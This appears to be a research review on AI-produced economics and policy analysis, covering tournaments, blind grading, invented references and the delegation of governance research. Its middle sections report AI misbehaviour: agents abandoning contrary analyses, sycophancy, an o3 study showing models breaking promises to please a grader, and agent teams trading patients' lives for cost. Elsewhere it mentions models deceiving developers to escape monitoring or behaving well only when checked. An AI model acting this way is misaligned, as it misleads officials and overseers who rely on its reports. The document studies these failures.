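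### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

Governments are most likely to need help with problems that economists haven't studied much. Zampa tested whether APE's papers are worse on these topics.

Zampa first measured how much existing research resembles each paper, which he calls literature support. A language model converted the paper's abstract, along with 1,674,731 economics abstracts published since 2000, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and a similarity of 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction. For each paper, Zampa found the 100 most similar abstracts and calculated:

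support = average of exp((similarity − 1) ÷ τ)

The constant τ (tau) determines how quickly a neighbour's value falls with distance. At Zampa's main setting of 0.1, an abstract with a similarity of 0.9 counts for 0.37, one with 0.8 for 0.14 and one with 0.6 for only 0.02. A paper on the minimum wage would have hundreds of close neighbours and so get a high score, while one on licensing AI developers would probably get a low one.

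Among AI papers, an increase of one standard deviation in literature support went with a rating 45 Elo points higher (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). Zampa adjusted for how many matches each paper had played and how many were against AI opponents. The effect is modest, since a 45-point advantage gives a paper a 56% chance of winning a match. It is also less than a tenth of the gap between AI and human papers, so APE's papers on familiar subjects still lose to published ones.

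The corresponding figure for human papers was 11 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. But with only 41 papers, the interval runs from −34 to 56, so the true effect could be as large as for AI papers. Zampa tested the difference between the two groups directly and found it statistically significant for the TrueSkill ranking but not for Elo.

This pattern could arise because Claude writes better papers when it has learned from many similar ones, or because the judge, itself a language model, prefers topics it knows. Zampa favours the first explanation because a judge with such a preference should have applied it to human papers too. The small sample weakens this argument. So does the fact that an economist's paper on an obscure subject has to be unusually good to get into a top journal, which could cancel out any bias the judge has against such subjects. Popular topics also tend to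 have better public data, which would help an agent even if it had never seen the earlier papers.

All three explanations are reasons for concern about new policy problems. If Claude's papers really are worse on these problems, officials will get the least help where they have the fewest alternatives. If the judge is scoring the papers too low, an AI reviewer might reject good work on new problems. And APE can evaluate only policies that have been in force long enough to produce data, so Zampa couldn't measure the quality of papers on proposals that no government has tried. The drop in quality for those could be larger than his estimate implies.

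### Looking for selective reporting

In March 2026, Cunningham looked for signs of undisclosed search in 651 APE papers. He writes in his introduction, reproduced in Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*, that he extracted the papers with Claude Code and sent them to OpenAI for analysis.

P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until its result is statistically significant. The usual test for it uses the t-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error. By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if its t-statistic is above about 1.96, so p-hacking produces too many results just above that line and too few just below it. Cunningham found a spike at 2 and concluded that the agents were p-hacking.

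Cunningham withdrew the claim three days later, after a reader's question led him to see that rounding had created the spike. He had calculated the t-statistics from the rounded numbers in the papers' tables. Suppose an estimate is 0.024 and its standard error is 0.014, which gives a t-statistic of 1.71, short of significance. A table with two decimal places shows these as 0.02 and 0.01, which give a t-statistic of exactly 2. When he dropped the results with a t-statistic of exactly 2, his measure of bunching fell from 1.52 to 1.02, where 1 would mean no bunching.

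The same mistake had affected research on human economists. In a comment in the American Economic Review, Kranz and Pütz corrected an earlier study for rounding. They found that the evidence of p-hacking at the 5% level disappeared for papers using difference-in-differences but remained for papers using instrumental variables, another common method.

Cunningham's corrected result shows no sign of one kind of selective reporting in the APE papers, but it doesn't rule out others. An agent that switches to a different method or a longer period may get a t-statistic of 4, far from the threshold around which the test checks for selective reporting. Penn State's *AI can mass produce finance research papers indistinguishable human work* describes finance papers for which the AI wrote its hypotheses only after a pattern in the data had been found. A reader who sees only the finished paper would think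 the theory had predicted the pattern.

In *Claude Code 45*, Cunningham introduces a later experiment in which he gave minimum-wage data to 300 Claude agents and nudged some of them to expect job losses. According to Personal Learnings, the nudged agents tended to choose an older type of regression, extend the period to cover federal wage rises, and measure the size of the increase instead of just whether there was one. Each choice is defensible, but together they made the estimates more negative. According to their logs, these agents also abandoned analyses that contradicted the expected result.

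A similar nudge hardly changed the average estimates in the immigration study by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues. Cunningham's agents may have had more freedom over the method, or the effect of a nudge may vary with the question. In both experiments, someone with only the final paper could not have seen the problem. APE publishes its code, data and failed attempts, so a reviewer could check for it, but reading a thousand projects that closely would take a very long time.

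### What a win in the tournament is worth

The lab's precautions address some of the judge's possible biases, but not whether it can recognise a sound analysis. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) quotes the abstract of a relevant test. The economist Alexis Akira Toda gave several AI models four published theory papers, each with an error he had helped to find or correct. ChatGPT Pro sometimes built counterexamples and corrected proofs, but no model found a true error without substantial human guidance. Four theory papers are a small sample, and checking a proof differs from checking a regression. Still, APE's judge is a small, cheap model, so it is unlikely to reliably catch flaws that the best models missed.

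APE's drafts also go through several rounds of AI review before the tournament. This should remove real mistakes, but it also lets Claude Code repeatedly revise the papers to suit language models. If language models tend to favor features that economists don't, the AI judge will rate the papers higher than a person would.

The judge may also be biased in favour of the human papers. Zampa notes that it may have seen earlier versions of them in its training data. If it recognises a famous paper, it isn't really judging that paper blind.

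The tournament is harder for AI than most comparisons with people because of the papers it competes against. Two of the most demanding journals in economics had already accepted the human papers, whereas nearly every paper APE produces is entered. Cunningham argues in *Claude Code 29* that a fairer test is whether AI papers can get past the editors of good specialist journals, where most economists publish. AI papers could lose 83% of their matches against papers from the American Economic Review and its sister journal and still be better than a typical consultant's report to a ministry.

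In Grundl's contest, AI reviewers preferred the AI submissions, which shows how much the result depends on what AI is compared with. The AI submissions were up against work by economists who had not been chosen for a few hand-picked articles, and nobody had to find a good idea, which is where AI was furthest behind in Li's scores.

The most serious gap is that none of this shows whether a paper's conclusion is true. If an APE paper finds that a law cut unemployment by two points and the judge prefers it to a published article, the law may still have had no effect. The lab could test this by having agents analyse ordinary records from places where a randomised trial has already measured the effect, without showing them the trial's result. The lab would learn more about the value of the advice from a few dozen such cases than from thousands more matches.

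### Grading by people

Yanagizawa-Drott planned to produce 1,000 papers and have people evaluate them. APE reached 1,000 in April, but the lab does not appear to have published any human evaluations since. A catalogue entry, *Project APE* (2026), quotes the lab's warning that nobody has peer-reviewed the papers and that they should not be used to make policy.

The nearest substitute is individual economists' experience. Cunningham had Claude Code write a complete paper on cannabis legalisation and the labour market, which took about three and a half hours. Claude Code chose the topic, collected real government data and applied a modern version of difference-in-differences. Cunningham then found an error in how it had combined its estimates, and he credits his twenty years of experience with such methods for catching it. An official without that experience would probably have accepted the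 result.

In *Reflections on vibe researching*, Gans describes a year of writing economics papers mostly with AI and submitting them to journals. Human referees accepted a few, though none at top journals, and some better journals asked for revisions. Gans found the tools very useful, but concluded that keeping people out of the process, himself included, had led him to pursue weaker ideas than he otherwise would have, which the referees noticed. He still chose what to submit, so a fully automated system using the same models would probably do worse. But this is some of the only evidence in which people who didn't build the system decided whether the work was good enough.

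## Policy advice in use: blind gradings, audits and documented errors

If an official asks for advice on whether to raise the minimum wage, later events may never show whether the advice was good. Most of the evidence on AI advice therefore comes from readers who say whether they prefer it to a human's.

### Professional work graded blind

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such test. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own work. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation compared an AI system's work with a professional's without being told which was which, taking over an hour per comparison on average.

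In 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of GDPval comparisons. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* calls odd. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* covers newer models and ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, but its Elo ratings don't show how often models match a professional.

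Government was one of the sectors where the strongest models were already close to parity in 2025. But OpenAI's five government occupations are recreation workers, compliance officers, police supervisors, administrative services managers and social workers, with no policy analysts. The 84.9% is also an average over all 44 occupations.

The graders had the original request and its reference files, so they could check whether the work followed instructions and whether its figures matched the files, but not whether a recommendation would have worked. Even with these materials, two experts agreed only 71% of the time. The grading was not perfectly blind, since some models had recognisable habits and Grok's responses occasionally mentioned Grok by name.

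The tasks also leave out much of an adviser's job. They exclude work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge or on talking to other people, and the prompt explains the assignment in full, whereas a minister's request may be a single sentence. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such benchmarks to go with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can do a whole job.

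Checking the work takes up much of the time that AI saves. The professionals needed 404 minutes per task on average and GPT-5 needed about 4, but an expert took 109 minutes to review the result. Suppose the expert redoes every task on which GPT-5's work isn't better than a professional's, which was 61% of them. The average time is then:

4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If 85% of drafts were good enough, the total would fall to about 174 minutes. Nearly two-thirds of that would be review, so skipping the review becomes more tempting as drafts improve.

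Skipping human review of the model's work would be risky. When Patwardhan and colleagues had experts rate how bad GPT-5's losing entries were, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% were "catastrophic", a category that includes recommending fraud and giving a wrong diagnosis. The time calculation doesn't include the consequences of such mistakes.

### Legal, research and government readers

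In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 contract law professors wrote questions that students might ask and answered some of them. They then compared their colleagues' answers with those of two Google systems, without knowing who had written each answer. They preferred the AI answer 75% of the time, with similar results for policy questions and for questions about cases and doctrine. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers as likely to harm a student's learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers.

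The professors agreed with one another most often on the policy questions, about 77% of the time, so they were probably applying a shared standard rather than personal taste. Longer answers tended to win, but length and other aspects of style didn't fully explain the AI systems' lead. However, the professors were choosing the answer they would rather give a student, so an answer that set out the standard arguments clearly would do well even if the policy it favoured would fail.

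AI did less well in tests of longer policy documents, although those tests used older systems. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, produced two evidence reviews for government departments, one with AI assistance and one without. According to PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports* (2025), officials judged the human first draft to be stronger. The AI-assisted draft then needed 27.5 hours of revision, compared with 18.25 hours for the human draft.

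Both reviews used credible sources but shared surprisingly few of them. An official who received only one review wouldn't know that a different search would have found different studies. With just one review of each kind, nobody can tell whether AI caused the difference, since two human teams might also have chosen different sources.

Readers may also mark down a document because they know AI wrote it. In *Man vs. machine*, Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2026) separated this reaction from the quality of the text by randomly varying both who wrote a research blog and who readers believed had written it. Across 11 countries, people who use research rated the AI-written blogs marginally lower. People also did better than the models of the time on *Sci2Pol* (2025), a benchmark for turning scientific papers into policy briefs. On one summarising task, two human evaluators scored 94 and 92,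 while Grok-3-beta scored 83.

A trial with Colorado's labour department was more informative because it measured results as well as opinions. The department's staff decide who qualifies for unemployment benefits, and often have to send follow-up questions to workers and employers. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a system that suggests these questions and tested it on past claims. They ran a randomised comparison of questions from the AI alone, from staff using the AI and from staff working unaided.

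The staff rated the system highly, and its questions were much better than those in the department's old records. But it improved neither quality nor speed compared with the unaided staff in the trial, though it may have made work more consistent across staff. Without that control group, the department would have had good reason to adopt the system. The researchers had to use open models that could run inside the department's secure systems, so a frontier model might have done better.

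### Invented references in official reports

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review it had commissioned from Deloitte Australia for about A$440,000. The review examined the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it attributed a nonexistent book to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. The review contained other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

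Deloitte produced a corrected version in October that disclosed the use of GPT-4o. It also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed. Rudge pointed out that the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested that the original claim had not been based on any particular source.

A similar case occurred in the United States in May 2025, when a presidential commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the sources cited in the report did not appear to exist. One was a paper on teenage anxiety attributed to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who said she hadn't written it. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the government replaced the references. The Washington Post found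 traces of OpenAI's citation format in some of the references' web addresses, but the government did not confirm that it had used AI.

In both cases, outsiders found the errors after publication. Yet an invented reference is one of the easiest errors to find in a policy document, because anyone can search for the title. That search is about as close as policy writing comes to a unit test, and an agent with web access can run it on every reference before anyone reads the draft.

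Invented references should become rarer. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI reported that with web search, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. But a report whose references are all real could still have many that don't support the claims they are attached to, and finding them requires reading the sources.

### Agreeing with the user

Models trained on human approval can learn to tell people what they want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments on personal conflicts, people who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right. They also rated those replies higher, so a developer who relied on user ratings would encourage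 sycophancy.

The study was about personal advice, but ministers also want to hear that they are right. Code that a model wrongly approves will still crash, but if the model wrongly assures a minister that a rent cap is sound, the first sign of trouble may be a slow fall in new building, which the minister can attribute to interest rates. One easy check is to submit the same proposal twice, once as the minister's and once as the opposition's, and compare the advice.

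Obvious flattery has become less common. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to elicit them, compared with 14.5% for its predecessor. Subtler sycophancy may be harder to remove. When Claude Code was told to look for support for a hypothesis about immigration, it reversed its conclusions even though its estimates barely changed.

### Political slant

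Slant is hard to measure because people disagree about what a neutral answer is. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw most of the models as leaning left on many of the questions. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people perceived less slant.

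The study can't show how often slant leads to bad advice, because an answer that seems slanted may still be accurate, and one that seems balanced may give a weak argument too much weight. Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, argues that relying on language models entrenches dominant viewpoints while making them harder to see. On this view, models reflect the opinions of their engineers and of the people represented in their training data, but some scientists take the output to be objective. Crockett does not measure this effect, but it would be worst where most readers share the model's assumptions.

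A memo can be slanted even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a memo on the minimum wage might spend three paragraphs on poverty and one line on job losses, or the reverse. A fact-checker would approve either version. An official would have to know what was missing to notice the slant, and that is often what the official asked the model to find out.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less political bias than earlier ones, so this problem may also be shrinking. But the company designed the test itself, and the test measured how a chatbot talks about politics, not which options a model includes in a policy memo.

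### Persuasion at the cost of accuracy

Models can write persuasively about policy. In the experiments in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, people who read an AI-written message in favour of a policy rated the policy 2.9 points smarter than a control group did. Human-written messages raised the rating by 2.8 points. Telling readers that a text comes from AI may not make it less persuasive. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* describes an experiment that tested such labels on 1,500 Americans.

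*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied what makes a model more persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims.

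The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of these claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Not every persuasive answer is less accurate, and the researchers had told the models to persuade, whereas an official normally asks for an assessment. But developers who train a model on readers' preferences also reward it to some extent for being convincing.

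Policy readers are particularly exposed to this problem because they tend to see a memo full of figures as well researched. A memo with forty figures, six of them wrong, may look better to them than one with ten correct figures, and someone has to trace all forty to find the six. By contrast, a program with forty wrong numbers will probably produce obviously absurd results.

### Pleasing the grader

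During reinforcement learning, a model may learn to aim for whatever its grader rewards, even when its developer wants something else. The grader usually rewards what the developer wants, so good behaviour doesn't show which of the two the model is aiming for. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish these aims in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

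Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; the second copy's documents implied the reverse. Both copies were then given coding tasks in which the model had promised to be honest with a supervisor and could finish only by breaking that promise. If a model acts only on what its developer wants, the first copy should keep its promise more often than the second.

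They tested two versions of OpenAI's o3, from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both versions followed the grader, and the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version was very honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it could easily have scored high on an ordinary honesty test. On 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose on average during training.

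These were research versions, and the experiments involved programming rather than policy. OpenAI's released models also go through safety training, which may reduce the tendency. But of the four failures, this one is most likely to get worse as companies do more reinforcement learning. The researchers expect it to increase because working out what the grader will reward helps with many different tasks.

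If a model writes a program that games its tests, a developer can often catch this by writing new tests or using the program. A policy memo may have no test except its grader's opinion. Suppose a ministry has an LLM judge check that every memo considers the effects on poor households. A model could learn to add a paragraph that mentions poor households without estimating any effects on them, and the memo would pass.

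### Teams of agents

A large policy project would probably involve several agents, with one estimating costs, another reviewing the law and a third drafting the recommendation. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such teams behave as safely as a single agent running the same model. It tested only versions of Anthropic's Claude.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between saving money and saving lives. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, which brought the average to $1,445.

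The teams, each with a manager and eight programmers, chose to save money more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Results for a single agent, or for a team on another task, therefore don't reliably predict what a team will do.

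Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem if they did notice. Across all models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. In the news task, the behaviours explained much less of the gap.

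Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. In the best remedy, the manager both wrote down what the whole system had to do to be safe and made one agent responsible for safety, with the authority to change any part of the program. This brought the teams close to the single agents' level with nearly every model in both tasks.

The researchers also had teams of 11 or 12 agents write consulting proposals, which are closer to policy advice. The ten assignments ranged from managing a factory's waste to helping a client get around sanctions. Teams running Opus 4.1 wrote proposals that were less ethical than a single agent's, but the gap was smaller for most of the newer models. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' scores above the single agent's, and also adding a safety document raised them further.

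An LLM judge scored those proposals, so some of the improvement may be in how ethical they sound. The sepsis result is more solid, because the researchers could count the patients each program missed. In a policy team, the agent that estimates costs and the agent that reviews the law might both do their jobs correctly, and the combined reform might still cut off support for disabled people. This mistake would not crash any program, so one agent or person would need to be explicitly responsible for checking the whole recommendation.

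## Which parts of AI governance research could be delegated

AI governance research studies which rules, institutions and company practices would make AI safer and more useful. Its questions range from how many incidents developers reported last year to how people should share power with far more capable machines. An automated researcher could do some of this work today. How much to leave for later systems depends on when they arrive and how people could tell whether their answers were good.

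### Which questions can wait

AI strategy has far more open questions than people to work on them. Some strategy researchers therefore argue for concentrating on decisions that governments and companies will face soon, and postponing most questions about the later stages of AI development. If AI will eventually do a hundred times as much research on a question as people can do now, today's work adds very little unless someone needs the answer before then or the work improves the AI's research.

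On this view, researchers can postpone planning how to divide up distant galaxies and designing a legal system for people and superintelligent machines to share. But they need to work out now which checks on political power will stop working once AI does much of the work of government, because those checks may fail before automated researchers can help. Supporters of postponement still recommend a brief first look at the later questions, in case some of them are urgent after all.

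The main reply is that the help is uncertain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI does a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it does nothing extra. Work done now keeps its full value if the help never comes, but only about 1% of its value if it does. The first line below gives the expected value in this case, and the second gives it when the chance of help is 90%:

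0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.5

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.1

A 50% chance of help halves the value of working now, and a 90% chance cuts it to about a tenth. Halving the value often isn't enough to change what someone should work on, because the best project in one area can easily be worth more than twice as much as the best project in another.

The same reasoning suggests how a field should divide its researchers among questions. If every doubling of the work on a question adds the same value, the benefit of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the number already working on it. Under that assumption, if 100 people work on a question that can't wait, an equally important question with a 50% chance of abundant AI help should get 50 people, and one with a 90% chance should get 10.

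Sceptics doubt that the chance often exceeds 90%. The company with the best AI may not use it for this research, outsiders may not have access, and officials may need years to get used to an idea before acting on it. Supporters answer that some cases are clear. For example, someone living before the Industrial Revolution could have safely assumed that people would be much better at thinking about space travel by the time anyone went to the moon. They add that people working on late-stage questions should plan for a world in which the help never came, since that is where their work will matter.

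The case for waiting for AI to do the research is weakest where carrying out a plan takes much longer than researching it. For example, a network of laboratories that can detect a new pathogen takes years to build, no matter how quickly AI can design it.

### If coding skill arrives first

Postponing governance questions is safest if AI becomes good at policy research and coding at the same time. The systems that speed up AI development would then also speed up the analysis of what to do about it. If policy skill comes two years later, AI companies could make many years' worth of progress in the meantime, while governments relied on roughly the analysts they have now. Questions that looked safe to postpone would become urgent before AI could help answer them.

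The evidence so far suggests that the delay varies by type of policy work. Forecasting bots have nearly caught up with professional forecasters on short-range questions. But Fable 5, a much better research assistant than Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot, was no better at forecasting economics trials, and the agents in Project APE seem weak at choosing questions. The decision to postpone a question should therefore depend on which skill it needs. A forecast of next year's chip exports can probably wait for a better model, but a new way of thinking about who is liable for an AI agent's actions may have to come from people.

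Commercial incentives are a reason to expect the delay to be short. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* points out that research is hard to evaluate in nearly every field, and that the limiting factor is usually finding the right question. AI companies that want to automate medicine or their own research will need to train this skill even though no automatic check exists for it. Carlsmith also expects strong incentives to solve evaluation problems, but warns that companies may automate AI research first and solve those problems in other fields too late.

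### Judging the work and judging its source

Carlsmith distinguishes between judging research by its output and judging it by the process that produced it. In his example of a string theory textbook, a reader can judge the output by checking the book's claims. Someone who can't follow the mathematics can judge the process by considering the authors' reputation and how other physicists reviewed the book.

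Most judgments combine the two. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one, so the same alibi is much weaker evidence if the suspect could invent it easily. Similarly, forty pages of consistent detail in a policy memo used to show that someone had spent weeks on the subject. An AI system can now produce them in minutes, so officials need other evidence that the process was sound.

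For an AI system, much of that evidence comes from its performance on other tasks. Carlsmith suggests training a model on easy physics problems and testing it on harder ones that people can still grade. If it does well, people have some reason to trust it on problems too hard to grade. A government could similarly test a system on policies whose effects randomised trials have measured, before using it on policies that nobody can randomise. The method fails if the AI deliberately behaves well only when people can check its work.

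Carlsmith's three kinds of research differ in how easily people can judge them, and he recommends starting with the kinds that experiments or proofs can check. Automated researchers could then help find better ways to judge conceptual work. For example, they could run thousands of debates in which one AI argues for the right answer and another for the wrong one, and see which debate rules most often lead an uninformed judge to the right answer.

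The first step already works in some cases. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct faults in a model, such as deception or sycophancy, one at a time. They reliably improved scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving the model's general abilities. The researchers chose these faults partly because many of them have public benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that agents can handle problems that lack benchmarks.

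*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why the second step is harder. Nobody can directly measure whether skill carries over to a task that nobody can grade. The paper also predicts that errors in AI research will be harder to find than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model taking it.

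Bowkis and colleagues are mainly worried about AI alignment, where one wrong safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Many governance mistakes are easier to undo. A legislature can amend a reporting law that doesn't work, or give it an expiry date from the start. Research on reversible decisions is therefore safer to delegate, provided that someone measures the results.

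A more specific objection is that an AI's omissions are hard to detect. If an AI tells an official that a draft law overlooks small companies, the official can check by reading the draft. But the official can't confirm a report that the draft overlooks nothing without redoing the analysis. Rewarding the AI for useful criticisms doesn't fully solve this problem, because nobody knows which criticisms it failed to make.

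Carlsmith answers that, unless the AI is deliberately holding back, other fields face much the same difficulty. A company that asks an AI for a better way to train models can test each suggestion, but can't be sure the AI has thought of the best one. Companies therefore have good reasons to work on the problem. Also, the aim is only to match the best human experts, who overlook things too.

This answer is more convincing for AI design than for law. A company that misses a better training method loses some time, but a single overlooked consideration can make a law do more harm than good. Officials could at least measure this risk by taking twenty sound policy analyses, removing one important consideration from each, and asking the AI what is missing. If it notices 17 of the 20 omissions, its assurance that a new draft is complete is some evidence, but not enough to justify skipping human review.

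### The optimistic case and the need for a standard

*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* argues that developers could build trustworthy AI strategists with existing technology. Its author's most trusted writers and forecasters rely on public information and careful analysis rather than privileged access, and an AI can read the same information. Coding agents have also improved at hard-to-test tasks, such as writing simple code and clear documentation, so AI could also improve at strategy without a perfect way to check its work.

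The essay suggests several partial checks. An AI could predict what a particular expert would conclude after thinking a question through, or play complex strategy games. Other models could look for contradictions in its arguments. The essay also proposes recording an AI's advice today and having a much more capable AI grade it in ten years. The grades would help researchers compare methods but would come too late for the original decision.

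Forecasting has since developed much as this case implied it would, though Project APE's choice of questions is less encouraging. The essay also argues that better strategic advice would probably have only modest effects, because many bad decisions come from conflicts of interest or stubbornness, and often someone had already recommended the right course.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* explains that progress might stall because developers need some way to recognize good answers in order to improve a research tool, and a reader can't easily tell whether a new concept clarifies a problem or only feels satisfying.

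Forethought expects most tools to become fairly useful without solving this problem, because general models already make sensible judgments. The lack of a standard becomes a serious problem when developers try to make a tool excellent. Training could then push the tool towards answers that are convincing but wrong in ways nobody detects. If the latest model writes much more impressive memos about AI strategy, an official should therefore check whether the memos have improved in any other way.

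### Would mandatory incident reports reduce harm?

Policy questions usually combine tasks that are easy to check with tasks that aren't. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (Zhang, 2026) sorts research tasks by whether people can write down rules for them and how much unwritten knowledge they require. Zhang concludes that every stage of a project includes some work to delegate and some to keep. The paper argues for this framework but doesn't test it. Still, the framework suggests dividing a question into tasks before giving any of them to an AI.

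A government might want to know whether a proposed law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents to a regulator within 15 days would reduce harm.

| Part of the question | Check on the AI's work | Who should decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literature search | Open the sources and compare the results with a separate search | A specialist decides which evidence applies |
| Data analysis | Rerun the code and inspect a sample of original records | An outside statistician defines harm in advance |
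| Forecast | Score it against what happens | Officials choose the questions and an independent body scores them |
| Response of firms | Interviews, a pilot and later audits | The regulator judges which responses to plan for |
| Value judgment | Check that the advice states the trade-offs | Elected representatives |

The literature search should start with existing laws. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares several. The EU's AI Act covers incidents that have led to serious harm and sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days. California's SB 53 also covers some events that haven't hurt anyone, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of an incident.

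An agent can collect these facts in minutes, but some of its sources will contain mistakes. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) states that no jurisdiction outside the EU required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026, but California's SB 53 requires them within 15 days. An agent that relied on that statement would miss an obvious comparison. Reading the law settles the point, so this part of the search is safe to delegate if someone checks the important claims.

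AI reporting laws are too new to have much of a record, so the agent would also look at similar laws. Many US states require firms to tell people when a data breach may have exposed their information. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* that these laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%. Earlier versions of their research seem to have produced different results. HP Labs' *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008) quotes a draft that found no statistically significant effect, while Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports a reduction of 2%.

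The last two figures may be almost the same result, because breaches caused up to 35% of known identity thefts, and 6.1% of 35% is about 2% of all identity theft. An agent that listed the numbers without noticing this could report that the estimated benefit had tripled. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the laws' effectiveness "far from settled", and Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes research on how each law's details, such as whom firms must notify and who can enforce it, affect the result.

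Hospital incident reporting offers another comparison. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites evidence that incident reporting can prevent costly accidents and recalls, although the systems may be expensive to run. But *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites a study in which only 3% of reported incidents led to written recommendations for preventing a repeat. An agent could assemble a respectable bibliography for or against incident reporting, but a specialist has to decide how much an AI developer resembles a hospital, or a firm that fears losing customers after a breach.

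Data analysis is difficult for a different reason, which is that the number of reports can rise even when the number of incidents falls. *Incident reporting systems* describes a comparison of hospitals in which the reporting system contained only 15% of the incidents that reviewers found in patients' charts. Suppose AI causes 1,000 serious incidents a year and developers report 15% of them. If incidents fall to 800 after the law but developers report 45% of them, reports rise from 150 to 360 even though there are a fifth fewer incidents.

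If AI incidents fall by 20% in a year while AI use doubles, incidents per use fall by 60%. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that without separate estimates of use, a more harmful system looks the same in incident counts as a more popular one. The analyst also has to decide whether one fault that affects a thousand users is one incident or a thousand. An agent can run every version of the calculation, but someone else should choose the main one before seeing the results.

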